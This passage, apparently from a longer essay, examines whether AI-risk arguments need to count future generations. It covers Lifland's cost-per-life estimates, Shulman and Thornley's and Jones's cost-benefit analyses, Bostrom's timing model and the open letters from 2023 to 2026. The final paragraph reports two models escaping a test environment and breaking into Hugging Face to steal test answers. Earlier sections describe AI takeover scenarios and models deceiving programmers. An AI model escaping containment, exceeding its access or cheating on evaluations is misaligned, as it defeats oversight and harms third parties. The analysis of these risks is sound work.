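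Nanda replied that nobody will work on AI risk without accepting the arguments about AI, so teaching longtermism first only adds a step. He had met very few people who accepted those arguments and then chose another cause because they did not care about future people. He also worried that people who do accept the arguments might stay away if they saw AI safety as a project for people who worry about 10<sup>30</sup> unborn people.

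AI progress has not slowed so far. Since 2022 it has been faster than most forecasters expected, so nobody knows how many of the people who joined out of fear would have left if it had slowed. MacAskill described enthusiasm for speeding up AI as already common in Silicon Valley, and in 2026 Bostrom defended it in detail.

### What it costs to save someone alive today

In August 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland tested the claim that AI risk is a top priority even for people who give future generations no weight. He found it suspiciously convenient that someone who cares about future people should work on AI, and that someone who doesn't care about them at all should work on AI anyway. So he estimated what it costs to save one present life:

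*cost per life = money spent ÷ (people alive × risk × share of the risk removed)*

For the risk he used Ord's 10%. For the share removed, he used an old estimate by 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. The estimate gave no duration, so Lifland assumed 30 years, or $3 billion in total. It was also unclear whether 1% meant one percentage point or a hundredth of the existing risk, and he chose the more cautious reading:

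*$3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 10% × 1%) = $375*

He compared this with rough figures for other causes, again counting only present lives.

| Type of work | Cost per human life saved, or the equivalent |
|---|---|
| Existential risks in general | $125 to $1,250 |
| AI | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Pandemics | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as bed nets | $4,500 |

In these estimates, reducing AI risk is twelve times cheaper than providing bed nets. Lifland did not think this difference was large enough, because he considered the inputs so uncertain that any two estimates within a factor of 10 to 100 of each other were roughly equal. He concluded that giving AI strong priority may require caring about future people.

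The other rows are at least as shaky. A commenter pointed out that the top one is based on what some funders said they would pay, which does not show that anyone could do the work at that price. The animal welfare figure depends on how much a chicken's suffering counts relative to a person's. Lifland wrote that he had assumed nuclear risk was as easy to reduce as pandemic risk, but he priced each 1% of nuclear risk at $25 billion, while his pandemic row implies about $2.4 billion. At the lower price, preventing nuclear war would cost about $120 per life saved, less than the figure for AI.

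The same formula gives the lowest risk at which AI work still matches bed nets:

*$3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 1% × $4,500) ≈ 0.8%*

Nanda's 1% is just above this break-even point and implies a cost of $3,750 per life saved. His 0.1% for pandemics implies a much higher cost, about $31,000 per life, even with Lifland's optimistic view of pandemic work.

If AI safety work is ten times less effective than Lifland assumed, the break-even risk rises to about 8%. Ord's estimate would still exceed that, but Carlsmith's original 5% would not, and neither would the median answer in the surveys of AI researchers. If a catastrophe would also prevent 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, Bostrom's cautious figure, the break-even risk falls to about one in 150 million, or one in 15 million if the work is ten times less effective. The near-term case therefore depends on a roughly correct estimate of what safety research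 achieves, whereas counting future lives leads to the same conclusion even if that estimate is badly wrong.

Moskovitz, whose money Open Philanthropy was giving away, thought the near-term case still held under Lifland's estimates. He replied that if work on existential risks is 4 to 20 times better than the alternatives without counting future people, that is hardly a "slam dunk" argument for having to count them. He added that work on pandemics would also do a lot of good even if it didn't prevent an existential catastrophe. Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, agreed that this followed from those estimates, but thought AI risk was substantially harder to reduce than Lifland had assumed, given the projects available to fund. In his view, valuing future people might be necessary for work on AI risk to be more cost-effective than bed nets. On the other hand, if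 80,000 Hours had meant a full percentage point, the cost would be under $40 a life, so estimates could differ by a factor of ten depending on how readers understood one sentence.

Another commenter pointed out that many of today's 8 billion people will have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century. If the catastrophe were equally likely in each of the next hundred years, and people now alive have 40 years left on average, only about 40% of them would still be alive when it happened. The cost per present life would then rise from $375 to about $940, and the break-even risk to about 2%. Lifland's figure would barely change if the catastrophe came in the next decade or two, so shorter timelines strengthen the near-term case even when the total risk stays the same.

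### Diminishing returns

Benjamin Todd agreed with Lifland and thought the problem would get worse as more money arrived. At the time, people were spending less than $300 million a year on the most important work against existential risks. Todd guessed that the first $10 billion might cut the total risk by a percentage point, saving lives about 20 times more cheaply than GiveWell's best charities. The next percentage point might cost more than $100 billion, which would remove most of that advantage. He expected the world to spend at least tens of billions over the following decades. A new donor's money would come at the end of that total, where he thought each dollar would do 10 to 100 times less good than a dollar in the first billion.

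If Lifland's figure of $375 per present life saved applies to the earliest donations, later donors would pay between $3,750 and $37,500 per life. The low end is slightly less than the cost of saving a life with bed nets, and the high end is much more.

Todd thought the argument could count future generations without relying on astronomical numbers. He suggested that existential risk would be the top priority for anyone who values future generations at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one, a modest requirement next to 10<sup>16</sup> lives. At $37,500 a life, counting about eight generations the size of today's population lowers the cost per life to that of bed nets. Many people who have never heard of longtermism would agree that those generations matter, and Todd thought common-sense ethics already gives them some weight.

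Yglesias called the idea of prioritising one problem over another "a little bit fake", because most people run out of useful things to do about AI almost immediately. As a columnist, he could occasionally say that the people working on it were not cranks, but saying it every week would bore his readers. Lifland accepted this argument for Yglesias but not for a student choosing a career, who does have to pick one problem. Yglesias conceded that his reasoning did not cover that choice.

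### Whether it is honest to leave future people out

Lifland's calculation raised a concern about honesty. If advocates prioritize AI risk over bed nets partly because they care about future people, they mislead their listeners by saying that the danger to the present generation is reason enough. This bothered him most when the listener might spend a career on the problem, because he wanted such people to have coherent reasons for doing so. He was less sure that it mattered with donors, and even less sure with policymakers.

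Alexander replied that hardly anyone faces the choice in Lifland's table. He argued that ordinary people choosing between saving themselves and everyone they love from death and giving chickens bigger cages would not consult a cost-effectiveness estimate. Effective altruists did not follow the table either, since they were spending more on global health than on AI and animal welfare combined. A perfectly consistent philosopher would have a dozen other awkward questions to settle, such as whether human extinction would be partly good because it would end factory farming, so Alexander saw no reason to single out the question about future people.

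He then said his own view rested on the belief that human extinction would be "extra bad", worse even than a disaster that killed many billions of people. Lifland answered that advocates would be less misleading if they said this openly, but that Alexander's post had left it out.

Lifland was right about that. The belief that extinction is worse than the deaths it involves is a belief about the future, even if nobody puts a number on it. It also affects which dangers people put first. Sam Altman asked on Twitter why the prospect of AI killing everyone was not a strong enough argument by itself. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied that the worst nuclear war might kill one or two billion people and extinction would kill eight billion. Extinction is four to eight times worse if only those deaths count, but the two are hardly comparable if everyone who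 would have lived afterwards counts too.

The pitch can also mislead because "you and everyone you know" sounds like an appeal to self-interest, which does not justify a donation. On Lifland's figures, $3 billion lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, so a gift of $1,000 lowers the donor's own chance of dying by about one in three billion. At the roughly $10 million per life that American regulators use to value safety, that protection is worth a third of a cent. Lifland likewise argued that people who cared only about themselves and their families would do better to enjoy the time they have. The near-term case can do without future generations, but as a reason to give money it still depends on concern for the other 8 billion people the donation protects.

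### What governments can justify to their own citizens

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do much more about catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. They reason that a government can act for everyone it protects, so its citizens do not need to be altruistic, and that governments spend far more to save a life than donors to bed nets do.

Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot rely on the stakes argument. Many voters reject its premise that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss. If the premise is accepted, the argument justifies almost any sacrifice by people alive today in return for a slightly smaller risk. A government that took it seriously could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from mildly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave and train to restart civilisation.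 To fund this, it would raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care, parks and sport. Voters would soon remove such a government, so Shulman and Thornley call the policy democratically unacceptable.

They propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. American agencies already use it to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and it counts what citizens themselves would pay to be safer. Shulman and Thornley first estimate the danger to an average American, defining a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people:

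1. Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one.
2. If the risk is the same in every decade, it comes to 1.85% per decade.
3. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each person's risk is at least five-ninths of 1.85%, or 1.03%.
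4. About 6% of Americans will die of something else during the decade, which brings the figure to about 1%.

That is around ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident. AI contributes more than half of the risk, and its figure is the most doubtful. Ord's 10% covers every outcome that destroys humanity's long-term potential, including some in which people live on under the permanent control of machines, but Shulman and Thornley count all of it as catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They warn that the AI estimates are the most speculative of the three, and that the danger may be lower this decade than in later ones.

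They then list measures for the United States government that would cost about $320 billion over ten years, and round this up to $400 billion. The list includes prototype vaccines, protective equipment, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They assume that the whole package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by at least a tenth of a percentage point. That lowers each American's risk by about 0.055%:

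*0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 lives*

The Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life is $7 million, which makes these lives worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the highest rate agencies have to use, the benefit is $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive, so the benefits exceed the cost without counting foreigners or anyone born later. With assumptions they find more reasonable, including a risk reduction of half a percentage point, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

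The assumed risk reduction of a tenth of a percentage point is the weakest number here, as tractability was in Lifland's calculation. To support it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the assumption easier to picture but provides no evidence for it. Their case for pandemic spending has firmer support. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and preventing one in five such pandemics would pay for the pandemic measures even without counting any risk of extinction.

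The case for AI work can't rely on that support, but AI work is a small part of the total cost, at no more than $10 billion. On Shulman and Thornley's lowest valuation, its benefits cover its cost if it removes about one part in 700 of the decade's AI risk. This threshold is much easier to meet than Lifland's, as the table shows. Every row uses his assumption that $3 billion removes 1% of the risk, and ignores discounting.

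| Whose lives count | Acceptable cost per life | Lowest AI risk that justifies the work | The same, if the work is ten times less effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive today | $4,500 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 10<sup>16</sup> future people | $4,500 | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 15 million |
| 330 million Americans | $7 million | 0.013% | 0.13% |

For a donor who counts only present people, the case works only if the risk is fairly high and research is fairly effective at reducing it. The American government could justify the spending with a much lower risk or much less effective research. It counts only a twenty-fifth as many people, but it is willing to spend about 1,500 times as much to save each life. Even the superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 would be high enough. Lifland did not dispute this, but he thought effective altruists should compare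 AI with the best thing they could do anywhere in the world, not with a government's usual spending.

### What cost-benefit analysis leaves out

Shulman and Thornley expect this policy to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, because both would fund the most effective measures and later measures reduce risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes, and a 10% chance that an escape ends in existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, and better monitoring might halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point. A longtermist government would keep funding such measures long after they stopped being worth the cost to its citizens, but the extra spending would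 reduce risk only slightly.

The two policies still differ over nuclear war, which Ord thinks is fairly likely but very unlikely to end humanity's prospects. Nuclear war therefore ranks higher for someone who counts present deaths. The policies differ most over refuges, which are shelters where a few people could survive a disaster and rebuild. Refuges would save almost nobody now alive but might save everyone who would live later. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to persuade citizens to pay for such projects voluntarily. If Americans were willing to pay $5 each a year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year.

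They also ask longtermists to seek from governments only what cost-benefit analysis can justify, in private as well as in public. Longtermists who do this have an answer to Lifland's worry about honesty, because the reasons they give officials are enough to justify everything they request.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI alone. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. Jones also points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

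In his main scenario AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, with no weight on future generations. Jones also derives a simple test for when to spend nothing. Take the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, multiply it by the number of years available, and multiply again by what people would pay to escape the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the result is below 1, the right amount is zero. The main scenario gives

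*0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3*

Spending that is five times less effective lowers this to 0.6, and a risk of 0.1% instead of 1% lowers it to 0.3. Jones ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions. In 65% of them the best policy was to spend at least 1% of GDP a year, and in 33% it was to spend nothing.

One per cent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year, hundreds of times what Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI. Jones does not say which projects could use that much money well, and he had no data on how well such spending works, so he let its effectiveness vary from zero to almost complete. His result is good evidence that small risks to present people can justify large sums. But in a third of his simulations the best amount to spend is zero, mostly because the risk is low and the spending is also ineffective, and research on AI safety could prove that ineffective.

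### What people alive today would gain from AI

All these calculations treat AI only as a danger. People who care about their own lives also have to consider how AI might benefit them, which was MacAskill's second worry. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes the standpoint of people now alive and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now living will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

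In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

Developing superintelligence would be acceptable at any risk below 97%, but that threshold depends heavily on superintelligence curing ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%, which is still far above most estimates of p(doom).

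That model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk, with about 2.5% of the population dying in each year of waiting. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by only one percentage point. Waiting therefore loses more lives than it saves, and under his formula it is best to launch at once. The formula gives a delay of about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%. In 2003 Bostrom had argued that reducing the risk of losing everything by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years. The results differ almost entirely because the newer model leaves out future generations.

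Bostrom's models still support safety research, because a lower risk makes every launch date better. They are a problem for people who argue for a long slowdown only from the danger to the present generation. The best delay in the models is somewhat longer if people discount the future or value each additional year less than the last. People's interests also conflict, because the old and the sick have less time to wait than the young. Bostrom draws no firm policy from the models, but suggests moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing briefly before using it fully. In a discussion of the paper, he said that he would not endorse the present-generation standpoint all things considered, and saw it as one part of a more complicated view.

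In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the paper reckless despite these limits. He doubts that most people would accept a large risk of dying in the next few years for a chance to live to 1,000, and he expects many would find the question absurd. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble.

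Economic models give some support to both men. Jones had earlier studied how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth, and found that the acceptable risk can be fairly large if AI also lowers mortality. Houlden (2024) extended that work in *‘The AI Dilemma’* by allowing for a pause to work on safety and for growth that does not come from AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk, since people can then get some of the benefits without risking everything at once.

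Häggström also cares about people who are not yet born, whom Bostrom's calculation deliberately leaves out. Bostrom considers grandparents who would accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but he expects their preferences to be offset by those of young people who want an earlier launch for their grandparents' sake. This offset can only apply to grandchildren who already exist. A couple who hope to have children in ten years have a reason for caution that the model doesn't include, and that reason doesn't depend on any belief about galaxies or 10<sup>16</sup> lives.

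## Public statements and open letters from 2023 onward

Few people outside philosophy and economics read cost-benefit analyses of extinction. The public learned about AI risk through open letters, a magazine article and a bestselling book. None of these relies on counting future lives. Most give no probability of extinction, even though the argument for protecting people alive today needs one.

### "AGI Ruin"

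In 2014, Yudkowsky put the danger from AI above 50%. By June 2022, when he posted "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" on the rationalist forum LessWrong, he thought disaster was nearly certain. In the version that MIRI later published, he says he would settle for an AI that completes some enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. But he thought developers using existing methods were not on course even to get the probability of killing everyone below "roughly 1".

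He gives more than forty reasons, and the central ones form a chain:

1. AI will not stop at human ability. The game-playing program AlphaZero overtook everything people knew about Go after about a day of playing against itself.
2. A much smarter system would need little more than an internet connection. It could email DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribe or persuade someone to mix them into the beginnings of a microscopic factory.
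3. Cautious developers cannot solve the problem by abstaining. Two years after one group becomes able to destroy the world, Yudkowsky expects five others to be able to.
4. Somebody therefore has to make a dangerously capable system safe on the first attempt. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one.
5. Developers can practise only on weaker systems, and some faults, such as deliberately deceiving the programmers, may not appear until a system is strong.

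Yudkowsky thought the problem could be solved in principle. He guessed that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build a safe superintelligence in about six months. He was nearly certain of disaster for people who have only present methods, limited time and no second try. He did not predict the year it would happen.

The argument relies heavily on its last step to turn a danger into a near-certainty. Paul Christiano, who agreed with much of the list, replied that people can still learn beforehand even if they have to succeed on the first critical try. If weaker systems show milder versions of the same faults, developers can study them while mistakes are still survivable, and the probability of disaster is well below 1. Carlsmith also expected such warnings.

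### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4. The institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree to one.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" argued mostly through questions. It asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda, whether people should automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones, and whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might one day replace them and "risk loss of control of our civilization." The body of the letter does not use the word "extinction," give any probability, or mention future generations, so someone worried only about jobs could have signed it.

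The letter's main argument is that AI development is moving too fast. The institute described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control, and wanted developers to be confident that a powerful system was safe before they built it. This reverses the burden of proof, since companies would have to show that the chance of disaster was small and critics would no longer have to estimate it.

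According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and others, assuming that AGI was possible and would come "sooner than many expected". Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. The total eventually passed 31,000. Some of the first names were false because the letter leaked before the institute could check them. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, noted that few people from the leading labs had signed.

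One hostile reply came from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors, whose paper on the dangers of language models is the first work the letter cites. They argued that talk of hypothetical powerful minds, which they blamed on longtermism, distracted people from the harm AI companies were already doing. The letter did not mention future generations, although its references include Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Carlsmith's report. Critics evidently may attribute the stakes argument to the people behind a text even when the text leaves it out. The institute answered that it was also deeply concerned about present harms and had supported rules against them.

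None of the leading labs paused. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he thought the letter was deeply flawed and declined to sign it, but was glad it existed. He now says he was wrong to be glad. For years afterwards, he writes, opponents used the letter to mock anyone worried about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted an immediate halt.

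### Yudkowsky in TIME

Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought it understated the problem. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He added that he did not mean "maybe possibly some remote chance". He gave no date either, though he thought learning to make superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years.

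In the article, the next generation means children who are already alive. Yudkowsky quotes an email from his partner about a girl called Nina, who lost a tooth the week GPT-4 came out, and writes about the grief of thinking that she will not get to grow up. His argument doesn't depend on the longtermist claim that far more than Nina's life is at stake.

His proposals went much further than a six-month pause. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for armies, and a limit on computing power that would fall over time. He said that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, the countries in it should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at "some risk of nuclear exchange".

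How reasonable that is depends on the probability of disaster. As a rough calculation, suppose that an airstrike would certainly prevent an AI disaster, that the disaster would kill 8 billion people, and that the worst nuclear war would kill 2 billion, the upper figure Buterin had suggested. If the chance of disaster is 95%, the strike saves 7.6 billion lives in expectation and would be worth it even if it made nuclear war certain. If the chance is 1%, the strike saves 80 million lives in expectation and is worth it only if the chance of starting a nuclear war is below 4%. Yudkowsky could therefore defend his policy without counting future people, but only because he was so sure of the outcome. Most researchers and forecasters who have published estimates would reach a much less drastic conclusion from the same calculation.

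Many readers thought Yudkowsky had called for nuclear strikes. In notes he added over the next two days, he said he opposed any first use of nuclear weapons and had meant the risk that the other country would retaliate. He also said he did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

The phrase about everyone on Earth reached the White House almost at once. In *Facing ai extinction*, the machine learning researcher David Krueger (2023) describes how a journalist asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether it was crazy to worry about this, and how she could not suppress her laughter. Krueger wrote that unfortunately it was not crazy. Yudkowsky's friends had told him that people outside the industry tended to react differently when they first heard about the risk, saying "maybe we should not build AGI, then". A few second-hand conversations are weak evidence, but they fit Alexander's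 guess that ordinary people do not need moral philosophy to care about their own survival.

### The one-sentence statement

Krueger also had the idea for the best-known statement of 2023. The Center for AI Safety published it on 30 May as a single 22-word sentence, which says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, date or count of future lives. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the statement's preamble was more than twice as long as the statement itself.

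Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that the statement was deliberately brief, to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about which dangers were most serious and how to address them. A list of 30 proposals, he said, "dilutes the message". The preamble, preserved in a copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, gives another reason. People found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the centre hoped to create common knowledge of how many experts shared them. Hendrycks likewise described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed concern only in private. Krueger later told Canada's parliament that the subject had been taboo for most of his career and that researchers feared losing their jobs if they raised it.

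More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication, including Hinton, Bengio, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neither LeCun nor the leaders of his employer, Meta, had signed.

Hendrycks said in *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that he gathered the signatures in stages. He first approached people who would sign alone, then those who needed to see two or three friends on the list, and then those who needed seven. This took about a month, and he thinks emailing everybody at once "would have completely failed". The signatures are therefore good evidence of what prominent people were willing to say alongside others, but weaker evidence of their independent judgment, since some signed partly because others had.

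The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is a weaker claim than many longtermists would make, since Ord had put the existential risk from AI at a hundred times that from nuclear war. It also ignores Parfit's distinction between killing nearly everyone and killing everyone. But most readers thought of pandemics and wars as things that could really happen to them, and were startled to see AI on the same list. The list implies that extinction from AI is also a realistic danger, without saying how likely it is. A signatory could accept the statement believing that the risk was 50%, or that it was one in a million and mattered because of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, though hardly anyone hearing it on the news would have thought of the second reading.

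Others soon restated the sentence in stronger terms. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about the risk's size, though the signatories had agreed only to a claim about its priority. When MIRI republished "AGI Ruin", it cited the statement in a new opening as evidence that people now fairly commonly accept that AGI is "a lethally dangerous technology". Someone who thinks the risk is 1% could sign the statement but would reject almost everything in the essay.

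The statement gives no reasons, so sceptics had little to argue against. Critics quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* called it more of the same hype, and pointed to exploited workers, stolen data and AI's energy use. *Existential Risk?*, a letter in the newsletter of the online education company DeepLearning.AI, expressed respect for the scientists who had signed but asked for a conversation about realistic risks. Roose remarked that researchers sometimes stopped short of explaining how the disaster would happen. Hendrycks had avoided explanations because his signatories would have disagreed about them.

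### P(doom) and a survey claim that lost its details

When a statement warns of a risk without giving its size, people are likely to ask how big it is. During 2023 interviewers began asking executives and officials this question in the vocabulary of the rationalist forums. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe might be between 10% and 25%. Lina Khan, then chair of America's Federal Trade Commission, answered 15% on a *New York Times* podcast and called herself an optimist. Neither gave a time frame or a calculation. Their figures still changed the public discussion, because listeners could compare 15% with the risks of flying or smoking without knowing anything about neural networks.

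In 2023 journalists and campaigners often repeated that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. The claim comes from the 2022 AI Impacts survey's narrower question about extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI. The median answer was 10%, so half of those who answered gave 10% or more.

In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin cited the survey result in an essay for *The New York Times*. They kept the words about disempowerment in brackets, but presented the answer as the view of half of a group of more than 700 leading researchers. They asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it thought it had a 10% chance of crashing. In a talk the same month, called "The A.I. Dilemma", Harris and Raskin shortened the result further, saying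 that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10% or greater chance that humans go extinct.

A careful reader of the survey would have known several things that the audience of the talk did not:

- Most of the researchers invited had not replied, and AI Impacts put this question to only some of those who did.
- The answers covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose power.
- Because the general question had a median of 5%, "half of AI researchers put the risk at 5% or less" would have been just as accurate.
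- The question had no deadline, whereas a passenger boarding a plane is worried about the next few hours.

The claim had some basis. In the larger survey later that year, roughly two-fifths to half of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, which is still alarming. But the campaigners chose the question with the highest median and then dropped the part of it that did not involve anyone dying, which seriously weakens an argument that depends on a probability.

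### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had become MIRI's president, turned "AGI Ruin" into a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect everyone everywhere to die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding. They decline to say when, and argue that some things about the future are much easier to predict than others. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, even though nobody can say where each molecule will go.

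Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training strengthens whatever internal machinery produces good results, and developers cannot inspect that machinery to learn what it is aiming at. They compare this to evolution, which rewarded people's ancestors for eating energy-rich food but produced a species that invents calorie-free sweeteners. In their view, a superintelligence might care about something equally far from what its trainers intended, and people would be in its way.

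The comparison with evolution shows that training for one thing can produce a preference for another. It is less convincing as a reason for near-certainty, because developers can, if imperfectly, inspect their results, test them in new situations and start again, none of which was possible in evolution. As with "AGI Ruin", the disagreement is about how much people can learn from systems too weak to kill them.

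The book became a bestseller. Its argument depends entirely on likelihood and applies even to readers who care only about themselves and the people around them. Unlike the stakes argument, however, it requires readers to accept that the probability is close to 1.

### The call for a prohibition

A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely. Its preamble defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and notes that leading companies aim to build it "in the coming decade". The list of worries begins with people becoming economically obsolete and ends with "even potential human extinction".

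The statement also gives no probability. A person can support the ban without believing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, as long as they think nobody has shown that it wouldn't. Like the pause letter, the statement makes a likelihood argument with the burden of proof reversed. Its second condition, "public buy-in", turns Häggström's point about consent into a requirement that would apply even if the risk were small.

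The statement attracted an unusual coalition because it required signatories to share so few premises. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside Prince Harry and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. By the end of the month, the Future of Life Institute, which funds Transformer's publisher, had counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of Hinton, Bengio and some researchers at the leading AI companies. The total later passed 134,000. Mowshowitz reports that in the institute's own polling, 64% of Americans agreed with the position and 5% preferred the status quo.

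Reversing the burden of proof also drew the sharpest criticism. Dean Ball, a policy writer, could not see how researchers would show that a superintelligence was safe without doing the research that the ban would forbid. He also thought that only a global body with practically unchecked power could enforce the ban, and that such a body would itself be dangerous. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied that campaigners had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Alexander defended vague statements, arguing that people have to learn that others share their concern before they can work out a plan.

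Ball's complaint is fair as a comment on policy, since the statement does not say who would judge whether scientists agree. However, the complaint does not weaken the claim about danger. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that the statement was not a request for a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. That pause would at least have ended automatically after six months.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

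On 28 July 2026, employees of the AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website listed 1,171 signatories, and Willison (2026) found 1,324 a few days later. Few people from the leading labs had signed the 2023 pause letter, but the signatories of this statement included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google's head of AI safety, and Amodei and several other Anthropic founders.

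The signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They see "a real risk" that capabilities will then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and no tools exist for slowing everyone down together. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They do not mention extinction or future generations, and they give no probability and no date beyond "close".

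Unlike the other two arguments, this one compares how fast capabilities improve with how fast people learn to control them. Someone who puts p(doom) at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% can both see danger in a widening gap. The request is also modest. The signatories ask for the ability to slow down, which is worth having even for someone who expects never to use it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that "they don't want a pause".

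Some signatories evidently held views that went beyond the shared text. In a personal comment on the site, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said people had to slow it down to survive. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge, which was also the Center for AI Safety's purpose in 2023.

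A disclosure by OpenAI a week earlier had prepared the audience. Two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to Nolan, Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. The breach also bears on the old dispute about "AGI Ruin". As Christiano had expected, a system not yet strong enough to do lasting damage misbehaved in public, and people could learn from it. But the developer was slow to notice, which is a reason to worry about the next breach.

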